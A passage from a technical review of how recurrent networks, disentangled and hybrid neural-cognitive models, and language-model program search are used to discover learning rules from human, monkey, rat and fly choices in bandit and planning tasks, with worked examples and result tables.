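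This analysis used networks with three or four units, although networks with 5 to 20 units predicted people's choices best. The equations therefore describe a simplified version of each person's play. They are also linear, so they can't represent a learning rate that changes with the current preference, which was one of the main findings in the monkey. Each coefficient gives an event's average effect, so an effect that is positive at one level of preference and negative at another could average out to almost zero.

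### Testing the findings in ordinary models

A pattern in a network's hidden state could be a quirk of the network. If it is a real feature of the animal's behaviour, then adding it to a classical model should improve that model's predictions. Ji-An and colleagues tried this with drift-to-the-other. In their hand-written version, the values change as follows:

- After a reward, the chosen option keeps a fixed fraction of its value and gains 1, and the other option loses a small constant amount.
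- After no reward, the chosen option's value moves part of the way towards the other option's value, which stays the same.

This model predicted the monkeys' choices better than models in which values fade towards zero, and almost as well as the two-unit network. This is good evidence for the new rule, because it has only a few parameters and keeps two values, like the models it beat. But the rule came from a network fitted to the same small set of monkeys, so a test on new animals would be stronger evidence. In people, *Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Reveal Flexible Context-Dependent Information Processing in Reversal Learning* reports a loosely similar result. A model that included perseveration and considered the other options' past rewards when evaluating a new reward outperformed classical models.

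The additions also improved the models of human choices. The new model of the four-armed bandit compares each payout with a reference level, so 40 points can count as a gain for one person and a loss for another. The unchosen options have their own reference level and sensitivity to the payout, so a big win on one option can reduce the value of the rest. In the new model of the two-stage task, a reward in one state can change the player's preference for the option that uses the same movement in the other state. For example, someone who wins by pressing the left button in the blue state might then favour the left button in the orange state.

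Ji-An and colleagues also used a second method that doesn't require anyone to write a new model. They simulated choices from the fitted networks and from classical models, and trained another recurrent network to tell the two sets apart. They then gave this classifier the animals' real choices. They report that the results supported their findings. However, because the fitted networks differ from the classical models in many ways, if the classifier puts an animal's choices with the networks, this supports the networks as a whole more than it supports any one of the features.

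### A network trained to earn reward

A phase portrait requires only a model's choice probabilities before and after each event, so researchers can draw one for a large network too. Ji-An and colleagues did this for an LSTM with 48 units, which they trained to perform a two-stage task. One state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping on every trial. The network learned to use its hidden state to track which state was currently better.

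The LSTM earned an average of 0.64 rewards per trial. Random choices would earn 0.5, and a player who always knew the better option would earn 0.68. (That player reaches the better state 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2.)

Earlier researchers had concluded that networks like this one use model-based learning, partly because the networks respond to a reward after a rare transition by switching to the option that usually leads to the rewarded state. But a Bayesian player tracking which state is better would also switch, so this pattern can't distinguish between the two explanations.

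Phase portraits can distinguish model-based learning from Bayesian inference. In the one-variable version of model-based learning, an unrewarded visit to the blue state moves the player towards indifference. A Bayesian player treats the same visit as evidence that the orange state is better, and may come to prefer orange. The LSTM's portrait resembled the Bayesian one but not those of animals that had done the same kind of task, so training a network to earn reward had not reproduced the way the animals decide.

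The match with Bayesian inference wasn't perfect. For a one-variable Bayesian player, each event has a single possible effect at any given logit. The LSTM's portrait had several parallel lines for the same event, because its response also depended on which earlier events had led to that logit. With 48 units, its hidden state could retain traces of those earlier events even when different histories produced the same preference. Earlier in training, its portrait did not match any of the known models, so a researcher who stopped training too soon would have studied a strategy that the network no longer used later in training.

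### Limits of the method

A phase portrait describes the network, and it applies to the animal only as far as the network has learned the animal's rule, which good predictions don't guarantee. In Xie's simulated bandit, described earlier, a GRU predicted choices well but reacted far too little when its rewards were swapped, so a phase portrait of that GRU would have understated the effect of rewards. Ji-An and colleagues' tests on simulated players make this error less likely in their work, and their networks fitted to different parts of an animal's data also made consistent predictions. Neither check can rule out the same error for a rule that nobody has simulated.

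The method is also hardest to use on people, the group psychiatrists would most want to apply it to. The clearest discoveries came from one- and two-unit networks fitted to animals with thousands of trials each. Networks fitted to people needed more units, and the linear equations that replace the plots leave out much of the detail. Keeping a network small enough to read may make it less accurate. The three- and four-unit networks that Ji-An and colleagues analysed for the human tasks probably missed some of what the larger ones had learned about people's choices.

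The GRU's design also imposes limits. An ordinary one-unit GRU predicted the animals' choices less well than a modified version with separate weights for each event, which lets each line in the portrait take its own shape. Ji-An and colleagues used the modified version for their one-unit results on animals. With two or more units, the ordinary GRU did just as well. But the GRU's update equation still restricts the kinds of curve a very small network can produce, so the shape of a line may partly reflect the equation and not the animal. For more complex behaviour, Ji-An and colleagues suggest trying other designs, such as the disentangled networks that Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, trained with a penalty for carrying excess information.

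## Can a network be built so that its parts can be read?

Keeping a network small limits how many numbers it carries forward, but each number can still mix several variables. Miller and colleagues saw this when they fitted ordinary two-unit GRUs to simulated players whose rules they knew. When the player was a Q-learner, the two units often matched the values of the two options. When the player followed a different two-variable rule, each unit's update depended on the other unit and on every input, and neither unit matched a variable in the rule.

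Two newer designs deal with this before training starts. The disentangled network of Miller and colleagues incurs a penalty for the information it carries forward, which pushes it towards a few separate variables. The hybrid network of Eckstein and colleagues starts from the structure of a Q-learning model and replaces its equations with small networks, one part at a time. (The word "disentangled" has a different meaning in *Disentangled behavioral representations*, the map of the Sydney patients described earlier, which separates the ways in which people differ from each other.)

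### Putting a price on information

The disentangled network has a hidden state of five numbers, or latent variables. On its way from one trial to the next, each variable z passes through a bottleneck, which scales it and adds random noise:

noisy z = m × z + noise with variance v

Training sets m and v separately for each bottleneck. When m is near 1 and v is near 0, the bottleneck is open and the variable passes through almost intact. When m = 0 and v = 1, the bottleneck is closed and only noise comes out.

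If training only had to improve the predictions, it would open any bottleneck that carried useful information, however slight. Miller and colleagues therefore add a cost. They measure how far the bottleneck's output is from pure noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, using the KL divergence, which here works out as

cost = ½ × ((m × z)² + v − 1 − ln v)

| Bottleneck | m | v | Cost when z = 1 |
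|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Partly open | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Open | 1 | 0.01 | 2.31 |

The total loss is then

total loss = surprise at the choices + λ × sum of the costs of all bottlenecks

The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much a bottleneck must improve the predictions to stay open. With both terms counted per trial, the open bottleneck in the table adds about 0.007 to the loss if λ is 0.003, so training will keep it open only if the variable lowers the average surprise by more than that. If λ is 0.03, the variable has to lower it by about 0.07, roughly a tenth of the 0.69 that results from guessing between two options. Training closes the bottlenecks of variables that don't help enough, so researchers don't have to decide in advance how many variables the behaviour needs, as long as it needs no more than five.

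### A separate rule for each variable

In a GRU, every unit can influence every other unit's update. In a disentangled network, each variable has its own small network that computes its update. This small network receives the last choice, the last reward and all five variables, and it outputs a target u and a weight w:

new z = (1 − w) × z + w × u

Q-learning is a special case. For the value of option A, if the player chose A, w is the learning rate and u is the reward; if the player chose B, w is 0.

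Each input to each small network passes through a further bottleneck, with its own penalty. The bottlenecks that stay open show which inputs affect each variable. If a variable's update has an open bottleneck for reward but not for choice, the variable reflects rewards regardless of which option they came from. Researchers can then plot each update rule separately, much as in the phase portraits described earlier. One more small network uses the variables to predict the next choice.

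### Recovering players whose rule is known

Miller and colleagues first simulated 1,000 sessions of 500 trials each, played by a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.3 and an inverse temperature of 3, the same settings as in the worked example at the start. After training, two of the network's five variables were open. Each followed the value of one option and changed only when the player chose that option. The variables were centred on 0 instead of 0.5, but this doesn't affect the player's choices, which depend only on the difference between the two values.

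The other simulated player was an actor-critic. It keeps a running average of all its recent rewards, V, and a preference between the two options. It judges each outcome against V, so if V is 0.8, a reward counts as only +0.2 and a missing reward counts as −0.8. The network again used two variables. One received only the reward and tracked V, while the other received the choice, the reward and the first variable, and tracked the preference. The Q-learner also has two variables, so the two players could be told apart by the inputs to each variable but not by the number of variables.

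They also simulated a player that listened to clicks on the left and right and reported which side had more. The player kept a running difference between the two counts and stopped updating it once it reached a limit. The network used one variable, which behaved the same way.

The results depend on λ, so Miller and colleagues trained three networks on each simulated dataset at each of nine values of λ, from 0.00001 to 0.1. When λ was very high, the networks were simpler than the true rule and predicted less well. When it was very low, they predicted well but had more open bottlenecks than the true rule needed. The networks with the correct structure were the simplest of those that predicted well, which gives researchers a way to choose λ when they don't know the rule.

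These tests favoured the method. All three players had one or two variables and simple wiring, which the penalty encourages, and the tests used far more data than a human study usually provides.

### What the networks found in rats

Miller and colleagues then fitted networks to the choices of 20 rats that had played a drifting two-armed bandit. Two of the team, Kevin Miller and Matthew Botvinick, had already worked intensively with Carlos Brody to model the same data by hand. Their handmade model combined fast reward-seeking, slower perseveration, and a very slow component they called a gambler's fallacy, after the mistaken belief that luck is due to change.

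Miller and colleagues fitted the models to each rat's odd-numbered sessions and tested them on the even-numbered ones, then did the reverse. With λ at 0.003, the disentangled networks predicted about as well as the hand-built model. With λ at 0.001, they predicted slightly better than the hand-built model and about as well as an LSTM. The restrictions therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, and an automated search produced networks that predicted as well as a model experts had spent a long time developing.

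For one rat, Miller and colleagues describe the networks they got with three values of λ:

| λ | Open variables | What the variables do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | Mixes reward-seeking with perseveration |
| 0.01 | 2 | A fast one seeks rewards, with some perseveration, and a slower one only perseverates |
| 0.003 | 3 | As above, plus a very slow one that changes how the other two update |

The slow variable in the last network changes how the rat learns from rewards and how strongly its past choices affect later ones. In the hand-built model, the slow component affects the rat's choices directly but has no influence on the other components. Miller and colleagues don't know whether the network's slow variable matches any existing model, and they leave a proper comparison between animals to future work.

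It is also hard to tell which of the three networks describes the rat. For the simulated players, predictions stopped improving once a network had the right structure, but for the rats, the best predictions on average came from a λ of 0.001, lower than any in the table. This rat's behaviour may therefore involve more structure than even the third network shows. Miller and colleagues suggest fitting several networks at several values of λ and inspecting them all. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the human judgement that the method was supposed to replace.

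They also fitted ordinary GRUs of different sizes to the same rats. The typical probability given to the rat's actual choice was about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points higher in larger networks than in those with two units. The gain is small, but Miller and colleagues consider it meaningful. Ji-An and colleagues found that one or two units were usually enough for their animals, so the number needed seems to depend on the task, the animals or the exact design of the network.

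The click task gave more familiar results. In the networks fitted to one set of choices, a single variable added up the clicks and leaked back towards zero in the silences. With a different λ, a network also had a second variable that dropped after every click, from either side, and then slowly recovered. New clicks counted for less while it was low. Researchers already include this kind of sensory adaptation in their models of the task, but the network learned it from the clicks and choices alone.

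### Do the same variables predict brain activity?

If a network's variables correspond to something in the brain, they should help predict brain activity as well as choices. Jain, Daw and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Simultaneous modeling of behavior and dopamine with disentangled RNNs*, using data from mice that played a two-armed bandit task while researchers recorded dopamine activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain area involved in reward.

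They trained a disentangled network on the choices and froze it. Then they trained a small extra network to predict the dopamine response from the frozen network's variables, along with the current choice and reward. In the table, a higher probability and a lower error are better.

| Model | Typical probability given to the actual choice | Error in predicting dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with forgetting, fitted to choices | 0.617 | 2.94 |
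| Q-learning with forgetting, fitted to dopamine | 0.500 | 1.67 |
| Average response with and without reward | 0.500 | 2.22 |
| Disentangled network | 0.602 | 1.66 |

The network predicted choices slightly worse than Q-learning did, and it predicted dopamine about 1% better than Q-learning fitted to dopamine. Its advantage is that it predicted both with one set of variables. Q-learning fitted to choices predicted dopamine worse than simple averages did, but this version of Q-learning had no extra network trained on dopamine, so the comparison is uneven.

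Jain and colleagues also report that the variables that predicted choices were the ones that predicted dopamine. This result is weaker than it sounds because the variables were fixed before dopamine training began, so none could develop specifically for dopamine. The extra network could use the variables that had closed during choice training, but these would have held little information. To find out whether dopamine reflects something that choices don't, researchers would have to let both kinds of data shape the variables from the start.

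*Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* applies the design to people in a more complex task, with hidden structure on several timescales. The data came from only 41 people, who did the task in a brain scanner, so the researchers first trained the network on synthetic data and then fine-tuned it on the real choices. The synthetic data came from a hand-written model, fitted to the same people, that learns which situations tend to follow the current one. The network learned a small set of variables that matched the abstract structure of the task.

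This gets around the shortage of data, but the network may have inherited those variables from the hand-written model. Comparing the variables before and after fine-tuning would show how much the human choices contributed to them.

### Replacing a Q-learning model one part at a time

Eckstein and colleagues instead start with a model whose parts already have a meaning, then loosen its restrictions one at a time until it predicts as well as an unrestricted network.

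Eckstein and colleagues used the dataset described earlier, with 617,871 choices by 862 people playing a four-armed drifting bandit. Each block lasted 150 trials, and each choice earned between 1 and 100 points. Each option's average payout drifted at random, typically by about 3 points per trial, with a slight pull back towards 50. Earlier studies had reused the same payouts for different players, but they generated new ones for every player and block. This gave the networks more varied situations to learn from.

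To find a strong classical model, the researchers compared 48 versions of Q-learning. The best had six parameters and two parallel parts. The reward part updated the value of the chosen option and decayed all values towards a starting level. The action part modelled perseveration. The model added the two outputs before applying the softmax.

They then built three hybrids. The table shows what each model uses to calculate the chosen option's new value, and how well it predicted the choices of 86 people who were not in its training data.

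| Model | What the new value can depend on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best classical model | Old value and reward, in a straight-line rule | 60.6% |
| Free-update hybrid | Old value and reward, in any way | 60.8% |
| Context hybrid | The same, plus the values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Memory hybrid | Reward and a separate memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | No division into parts | 68.3% |

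Guessing would give 25%. Eckstein and colleagues call these figures the percentage of choices predicted correctly, but they calculate them by converting the average surprise back into a probability, as Katahira did in the earlier example. The average surprise per choice was about 0.50 for the classical model and about 0.38 for the unrestricted network.

### Why one running value per option isn't enough

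The gap between the best classical model and the unrestricted network is almost 8 points. The update equation may be the cause. Perhaps a win of 80 points doesn't feel twice as good as a win of 40, or people learn differently from options they already value highly. Testing such ideas one by one would take a long time and might miss the right one.

The free-update hybrid tests them all together, because a small network can learn almost any relationship between the old value, the reward and the new value. It predicted no better than the classical model, since the 0.2-point difference could easily be chance. When Eckstein and colleagues plotted the rule it had learned, the lines were almost straight, as in Q-learning. So Q-learning's rule is about as good as any that uses only an option's old value and its latest reward, and a model that predicts better has to use other information.

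One candidate is the value of the other options. A win of 50 points is good if the alternatives give 10 and disappointing if they give 90. The context hybrid can take these values into account, and it closed more than half of the gap.

The memory hybrid closed the rest of the accuracy gap, performing at a level statistically indistinguishable from the unrestricted network's. In Q-learning, a value both summarises the past and drives the next choice. The memory hybrid separates these roles. Its reward part has its own hidden state, which has no direct effect on choices but changes how the next reward turns into a value. The action part has a similar memory for past choices. Removing any of the hybrid's remaining restrictions did not improve its accuracy.

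Eckstein and colleagues conclude that people keep a running estimate of each option's value along with richer memories that affect how they learn. They also tried giving Q-learning one extra number to remember, a learning rate that rises after surprising outcomes, but this closed only a little of the gap.

The memory hybrid turns a large reward into a high value and a small reward into a low one without using the option's old value, so it doesn't calculate prediction errors. Eckstein and colleagues contrast this with the gradual learning assumed in most reinforcement-learning models. However, the researchers left old values out when they designed the hybrid, so the result shows only that leaving them out did not hurt the fit. That is still informative, because the unrestricted network was free to keep a running average for each option and gained nothing from that freedom. But it doesn't prove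 that people have no such averages.

All the models used one set of parameters for all players, so the more flexible ones may also have gained from adapting to individual players.

### What people do that simpler models don't

Better predictions alone would be weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, so Eckstein and colleagues also simulated the game with each fitted model and compared the simulated choices with people's.

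Suppose one player has chosen the same option twice, winning 40 points and then 60, and another has won 80 and then 60. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.3 and a starting value of 50 would value the option at 50.9 for the first player and 59.3 for the second, so it would be more likely to choose the option again after the payout had fallen. For the same latest reward, people were instead more likely to stay if the payout had risen, as if they expected the rise to continue. The context and memory hybrids reproduced this pattern, but the classical model and the free-update hybrid did not.

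People also had habits that lasted for several trials. They often stayed with one option for a long time, then tried all four in a row before settling again.

| Measure | People | Free-update hybrid | Context hybrid | Memory hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average run on one option, in trials | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Average number of four-trial cycles through all the options | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
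| Compressibility of the choices | 1.73 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.74 |

Compressibility measures how much repeated structure the choices contain. A score of 1.73 means a standard compression program needed 1.73 times as much space for random choices as for the real ones. The memory hybrid matched people on this measure and roughly matched their run lengths, but still cycled through the options less often than they did.

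These comparisons make the memory hybrid's advantage harder to dismiss as a statistical technicality, and they partly explain it. A model that doesn't store the player's recent choices won't predict D after A, B and C, however well it learns from rewards.

### What the memory holds

The hybrid separates its memory from its values, but the memory is an ordinary recurrent network with dozens of units. To interpret it, Eckstein and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of units that vary most.

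The main component worked like a control for sensitivity to differences in reward. Suppose two options last paid 40 and 60 points. At low sensitivity, the hybrid might give them values of −0.5 and 0.5, and a player choosing between those two would pick the better one 73% of the time. At high sensitivity, the values might be −1.5 and 1.5, and the player would pick the better one 95% of the time. Sensitivity rose a little after large rewards and fell a little after small ones.

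Some of the other components depended on only the last few rewards, while others depended on the whole history and may have tracked how rewarding the game had been overall. These components contain no record of which option produced a reward, because the reward part never receives that information.

Eckstein and colleagues tested how much the memory matters by feeding the reward part 150 identical rewards, either high or low, and then the same new reward. The resulting values were very different after high rewards than after low ones, and the difference took up to several dozen trials to disappear. The same reward also produced lower values early in a block than later. This could make players explore more at first, since an option that has just paid well would stand out less from the others.

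People also responded faster when the sensitivity component was high. The hybrid's training data did not include response times, so this is good evidence that the component reflects something real in the players. Eckstein and colleagues measured sensitivity and response time relative to each player's own average in a block, so the result cannot be explained by some people being both faster and more sensitive to rewards.

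### Hybrids in other tasks

Similar hybrids have since done well in reversal learning. *Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Reveal Flexible Context-Dependent Information Processing in Reversal Learning* reports that a context hybrid also reproduced how people's choices changed around a reversal. *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* reports that the context hybrid again predicted best among several variants, in both humans and other primates. Both results support the idea that people judge a reward against the alternatives, but they provide less evidence about whether people also need a separate memory.

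*Flexible inference of learning rules from de novo learning data* (2025) finds evidence for longer memories in animals learning a task from scratch. It describes the animal's choice on each trial with a simple regression and uses a network to learn how the regression's weights change. These changes depended on the current weights and the latest trial, as in a standard learning rule, but also on rewards from several trials earlier.

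*Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (2025) used an automated search for equations and concluded that people update their expectations nonlinearly. The memory hybrid was also nonlinear. It turned rewards into values along an S-shaped curve, so a difference of 10 points mattered more in the middle of the range than at the ends. The nearly straight lines in the free-update hybrid were the best rule only for a model with no other memory, so they can't settle how people respond to rewards.

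### What each design cannot discover

A disentangled network is built on the assumption that behaviour depends on a few variables, each with a simple rule. If that is wrong, the network can still produce a simple description of the behaviour. Eckstein and colleagues' results suggest that people keep track of rewards over many timescales at once. Training would penalise a disentangled network for each of those records, so the network might keep two or three and drop the rest. It would also drop any real influence on choice that improved the predictions by less than the penalty for including it.

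The bottleneck particularly disadvantages slow variables because it adds new noise on every trial, so a value that has to last for 50 trials accumulates noise 50 times. To preserve the value, the network has to reduce the noise added on each trial, which raises the penalty. With the formula above, cutting the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.001 adds about 1.15 to the penalty on every trial. This may be why the very slow variable in the rat appeared only when λ was low. The bias against slow variables is a drawback for psychiatry, where researchers might be hoping to find a slow change in mood.

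The memory hybrid can represent many timescales, but it assumes that learning from rewards and repeating past actions are separate processes whose effects add together. It also applies the same reward rule to every option, and the values of unchosen options can only fade. It therefore could not detect a player who learned from rewards on one button and ignored them on another.

The memory hybrid also couldn't learn the "drift-to-the-other" rule that Ji-An and colleagues discovered in monkeys, in which an unrewarded option's value moves towards the value of the other option. Its reward part doesn't receive the values of any options, so it can't move one towards another. The context hybrid could learn this rule because it does receive them. A researcher who went straight to the memory hybrid because it had performed best on the four-armed bandit would miss the rule in the monkeys.

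Comparing each design with an unrestricted network partly guards against these failures. If a restriction hides an important part of the behaviour, the unrestricted network should predict better, and in Eckstein and colleagues' data it did not. But this test averages accuracy across everyone's choices, so a mechanism that only a few people use, or that matters only in rare situations, would barely change the result. To study patients who play in unusual ways, researchers would need to repeat the comparison within that group.

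Even a restricted network that predicts choices perfectly may not work the way the brain does, because different mechanisms can produce the same choices. Miller and colleagues therefore treat their networks as a source of hypotheses. They propose setting one variable to zero on certain trials, recording how the network's choices change, and then silencing the matching neurons in an animal to see whether the animal's choices change the same way.

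## Can a written rule replace the network?

Even when a network is designed to be readable, someone has to turn its plots into a rule. A computer can instead search for the rule directly by writing many short programs and keeping those that predict choices best. In *Heuristic search of heuristics*, Pirrone, Lane and colleagues used genetic programming, which builds candidate strategies from a fixed set of operations. Newer searches have a language model write the programs, so the rule can take almost any form.

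### How the search works

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted FunSearch, a tool first used on mathematical problems. Each program has the same inputs and outputs as a recurrent network. It takes the last choice, the last reward and a stored memory, and produces an updated memory and the probabilities of the next choice. The search repeats four steps:

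1. The computer picks a few high-scoring programs from a pool, which at first contains only a simple starting program.
2. A language model reads them, along with a prompt about the task, and writes a modified version.
3. The computer fits the new program's parameters, such as a learning rate, to half of each subject's sessions and scores its predictions on the other half.
4. The program joins the pool, and the better its score, the more likely the computer is to pick it again.

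The language model determines the form of the rule, and ordinary fitting sets its parameters for each subject. Castro and colleagues ran the search on half of the subjects and kept the rest for the final test.

In bandit data from people, rats and fruit flies, the best program for each species predicted choices better than the best hand-made model. According to a summary on the website Deep Paper, the best program for people made learned values decay towards their average and counted the trials since the player's last switch. But the programs didn't fully replace networks. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the work, found that a simple neural network still predicted rats' choices significantly better than the programs did.

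### Matching the network

Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with the earlier one, closed most of that gap with a stronger search. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, they ran each search for 100,000 steps on five datasets. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, in the typical probability given to the actual choice.

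| Dataset | Best programs compared with the hand-made model | Compared with the best recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four-armed bandit | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two-armed bandit | +0.50 | No significant difference |
| Fruit flies, two-armed bandit | +0.51 | +0.14 |
| Monkeys, three-armed bandit | +0.47 | +1.0 |
| Rats, two-stage task | +1.4 | +0.17 |

The monkey result provides little evidence about networks in general, because the network did worse there than even the hand-made model, probably for lack of data. For people, the network did better than the programs, even though the programs had the advantage of separate parameters for each person while a single network was used for everyone.

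The programs that matched the networks were not easy to interpret, although *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* describes models written as code as "inherently interpretable". One program defined 20 variables and contained several overlapping versions of the same prediction-error update. Kasenberg and colleagues used a formula that counts a program's variables and operations to estimate how much effort it takes to understand. The programs that matched the networks scored about 13 times as high as the hand-made models.

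The researchers therefore added a second search, in which the language model simplified the programs and the computer rejected any version that predicted too poorly. When programs had to keep only half of the gain over the hand-made model, they ended up simpler than the hand-made models, and the researchers could understand them easily. When programs had to keep 90% of the gain, the researchers often couldn't fully understand them. Written rules that match a network have so far rarely been easy to read.

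### What the programs revealed

The program for people could overwrite the chosen option's old value with the latest reward, while the values of the unchosen options drifted towards an average of recent rewards. The researchers found this update for the chosen option by having a computer delete or simplify one operation at a time and check whether the predictions got worse. Before that, the update had looked like gradual learning from prediction errors.

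Suppose all four options start with a value of 50 and a player picks A twice. We can compare a Q-learner whose learning rate is 0.3 with a rule that, on each trial, moves the unchosen values 20% of the way towards the average reward so far.

| Rewards from A | Discovered rule: value of A | Discovered rule: value of each other option | Q-learning: value of A | Q-learning: value of each other option |
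|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, then 50 | 50 | 57.8 | 56.3 | 50 |
| 20, then 50 | 50 | 42.2 | 43.7 | 50 |

The Q-learner is more likely to stay with A after the high first reward. The discovered rule predicts the opposite, because a high past reward makes the alternatives look better. Kasenberg and colleagues then found this pattern in the data. The latest reward encouraged people to repeat a choice, while rewards from two to ten trials earlier encouraged them to switch. This may also explain why, in Eckstein and colleagues' analysis, people were more likely to stay when an option's payout had risen. The low earlier reward would have made the other options less attractive, whether or not people expected the rise to continue.

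Another unusual feature of two of the programs was that switching once to a different option could erase the tendency to repeat the previous one. In the data, people's chance of returning to an option after one switch rose with the length of the earlier run, up to about five trials, and then fell. In the hand-made model, it kept rising. The researchers combined the discovered mechanisms into one program by hand, and this program reproduced the fall. But they had chosen its forgetting rule partly because it did well on this test, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Both patterns also came from the dataset that had produced the programs, so a new experiment would be a stricter test.

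The hand-built model of the rats' choices had three independent components, but in both the rat programs and the disentangled network described earlier, the components influenced one another. Because two very different methods produced this result, it is less likely to be an artifact of either.

### One program, line by line

Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, ran a much smaller search, with 200 programs per run. In their learning task, 386 people chose among three options. One paid out 80% of the time and the others 20%, and the best option changed every 15 trials. The search started from a published Q-learning model with separate learning rates for outcomes better and worse than expected. The best program it found works like this:

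1. Read three parameters: a learning rate α, an inverse temperature β and a forgetting rate γ.
2. Set the value of every option to 0.
3. On each trial, use a softmax to turn the values into choice probabilities.
4. Move the chosen option's value towards the reward by a fraction α of the gap, as in Q-learning.
5. Multiply the value of every other option by 1 − γ, then go on to the next trial.

With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, a win on A raises its value to 0.30. If the player then picks B twice, the value of A falls to 0.24 and then to 0.19.

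Anyone who can follow these steps can see that, in the program, people differ in how fast they forget, not in how much more they learn from good outcomes than from bad ones. Kwon and colleagues point out that the program also predicts that after the best option changes, people should be slower to find the new one if they haven't chosen it for a long time. They don't report a test of this.

Earlier models already included forgetting of unchosen options, though, including the one Katahira used in the simulations described earlier. The program's opening comment still labels it "risk-sensitive", which described the unequal learning rates in the starting model and no longer applies, so readers have to check what the code does rather than rely on its labels.

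### How much the starting point matters

Kwon and colleagues also used a planning task and a memory task. The planning data came from the first 548 people Gillan and colleagues tested on the two-stage task. In the memory task, 1,358 people judged whether they had seen a word before. For each task, Kwon and colleagues started some searches from a published model and others from a bare program with no theory of the task.

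They scored programs by their BIC on the second half of each person's trials. BIC is twice the total surprise plus a penalty for each parameter, so lower is better. The scores for guessing are calculated from the number of choices and options.

| Task | Guessing | Published model | Search from a bare start | Search from the published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 277 | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.3 |
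| Learning | 99 | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Memory | 69 | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Starting from a published model helped a great deal in the planning task but led to worse scores in the other two. In the learning task, one of the five searches from the published model found the forgetting program above, with a score of 70.3. The other four averaged about 75.5, barely better than their starting point. The searches from a bare start did better by finding ordinary Q-learning with one learning rate. This is the published model with one parameter removed, which lowers the penalty and accounts for about 3.8 of the 5.4 points it gained.

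In the planning task, the weaker starting points mostly led back to known mechanisms. The best program from a bare start was a form of Q-learning with forgetting that kept only two second-stage values and mistakenly used each for both a state and a button. A win with the first button therefore raised the value of reaching the first state, even if the player had been in the second state. A reader can spot this error in the program in a few minutes, but finding it in a network's weights would be very hard.

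A search that started from model-free learning scored 221.2 on average, almost the same as one that started from the usual mixture of model-free and model-based learning. Yet the best program from the model-free search did no planning. Only the search that started from the mixture led to a program with both forgetting and a new element, a bias against repeating a first-stage choice that had gone unrewarded.

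This matters for psychiatry because researchers use the weight on model-based learning to describe patients. In the best program from the mixture, that weight had no significant correlation with obsessive-compulsive symptoms, while faster forgetting had a weak one (0.15). The link that Gillan and colleagues reported between symptoms and model-based learning was marginal in these 548 people, so not finding it here doesn't refute it. But a researcher who started the search from a different point might have reported a different abnormality.

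### Programs that cheat

A search that rewards only good predictions will also produce programs that get them by invalid means. One of Kwon and colleagues' programs added a bonus to the option the player was about to choose, then predicted that choice. Others drew random numbers, so the same history gave different predictions each time. Their system therefore includes a Validator that rejects such programs. For example, it alters later trials and checks that earlier predictions stay the same. A second component, the Cleaner, removes parameters that overlap with others or hardly vary between people.

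With both components switched off, one search in the planning task reached a score of 37, compared with about 221 for the valid programs. In each task, two of the five final programs from GeCCo, an earlier program-search system, failed their checks.

A program can pass every check and still be a poor account of what people do. In the standard model of the memory task, a person says "yes, I saw that word" when the feeling of familiarity exceeds a threshold. The threshold is low for people who say yes readily and high for people who are cautious. The best program that the search developed from this model restricts the threshold to between 0 and 1, where 0 is neutral, so it can't describe anyone who leans towards saying yes. When Kwon and colleagues fitted and scored the models on all of each person's trials, their programs did worse than the standard model (89.9 against 83.5, where lower is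 better), although the programs had done better when predicting the second half of the trials from the first.

### Extracting an equation from a network

Another approach uses the network only as a step towards an equation. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* introduces SPICE, which fits a recurrent network to people's choices and then searches for short equations that describe how the network's internal variables change. The search needs a trial-by-trial record of a player's values, and the network provides estimates because nobody can observe those values directly.

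*Discovering dynamical laws for speech gestures* (2025) explains the general technique, which has had little use in cognitive science. The researcher lists candidate terms, and the computer looks for a combination that fits well while using as few of them as possible. Say the candidates for the change in an option's value Q after a reward r are Q, r, Q² and Q × r, and the first fit gives

change in Q = −0.29 × Q + 0.31 × r + 0.02 × Q² − 0.01 × Q × r

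Dropping the two tiny terms and fitting again might give −0.30 × Q + 0.30 × r, which is Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.3.

SPICE recovered the equations of simulated players whose rules were known. In a two-armed bandit, it found new equations that predicted people's choices better than existing models. It also allows people to differ in their equations, not just their parameters. The equations for participants with depression lacked a nonlinear term that regulated exploration in other participants. But a missing term doesn't always mean that the person lacks the mechanism, because SPICE drops weakly supported terms and may drop a real one when someone's choices are noisy.

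The equation can contain only terms that the researcher listed as candidates. SPICE's *Rescorla-Wagner with Forgetting Tutorial*, for example, has users add a separate mechanism for unchosen options. To find the monkeys' "drift-to-the-other" rule, a researcher would have to include the other option's value among the candidates. An equation that accurately describes the network also reproduces its mistakes. If a GRU reacts too little to rewards, as in Xie's simulations, the equation will too.

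### Does the language model favour theories it has read?

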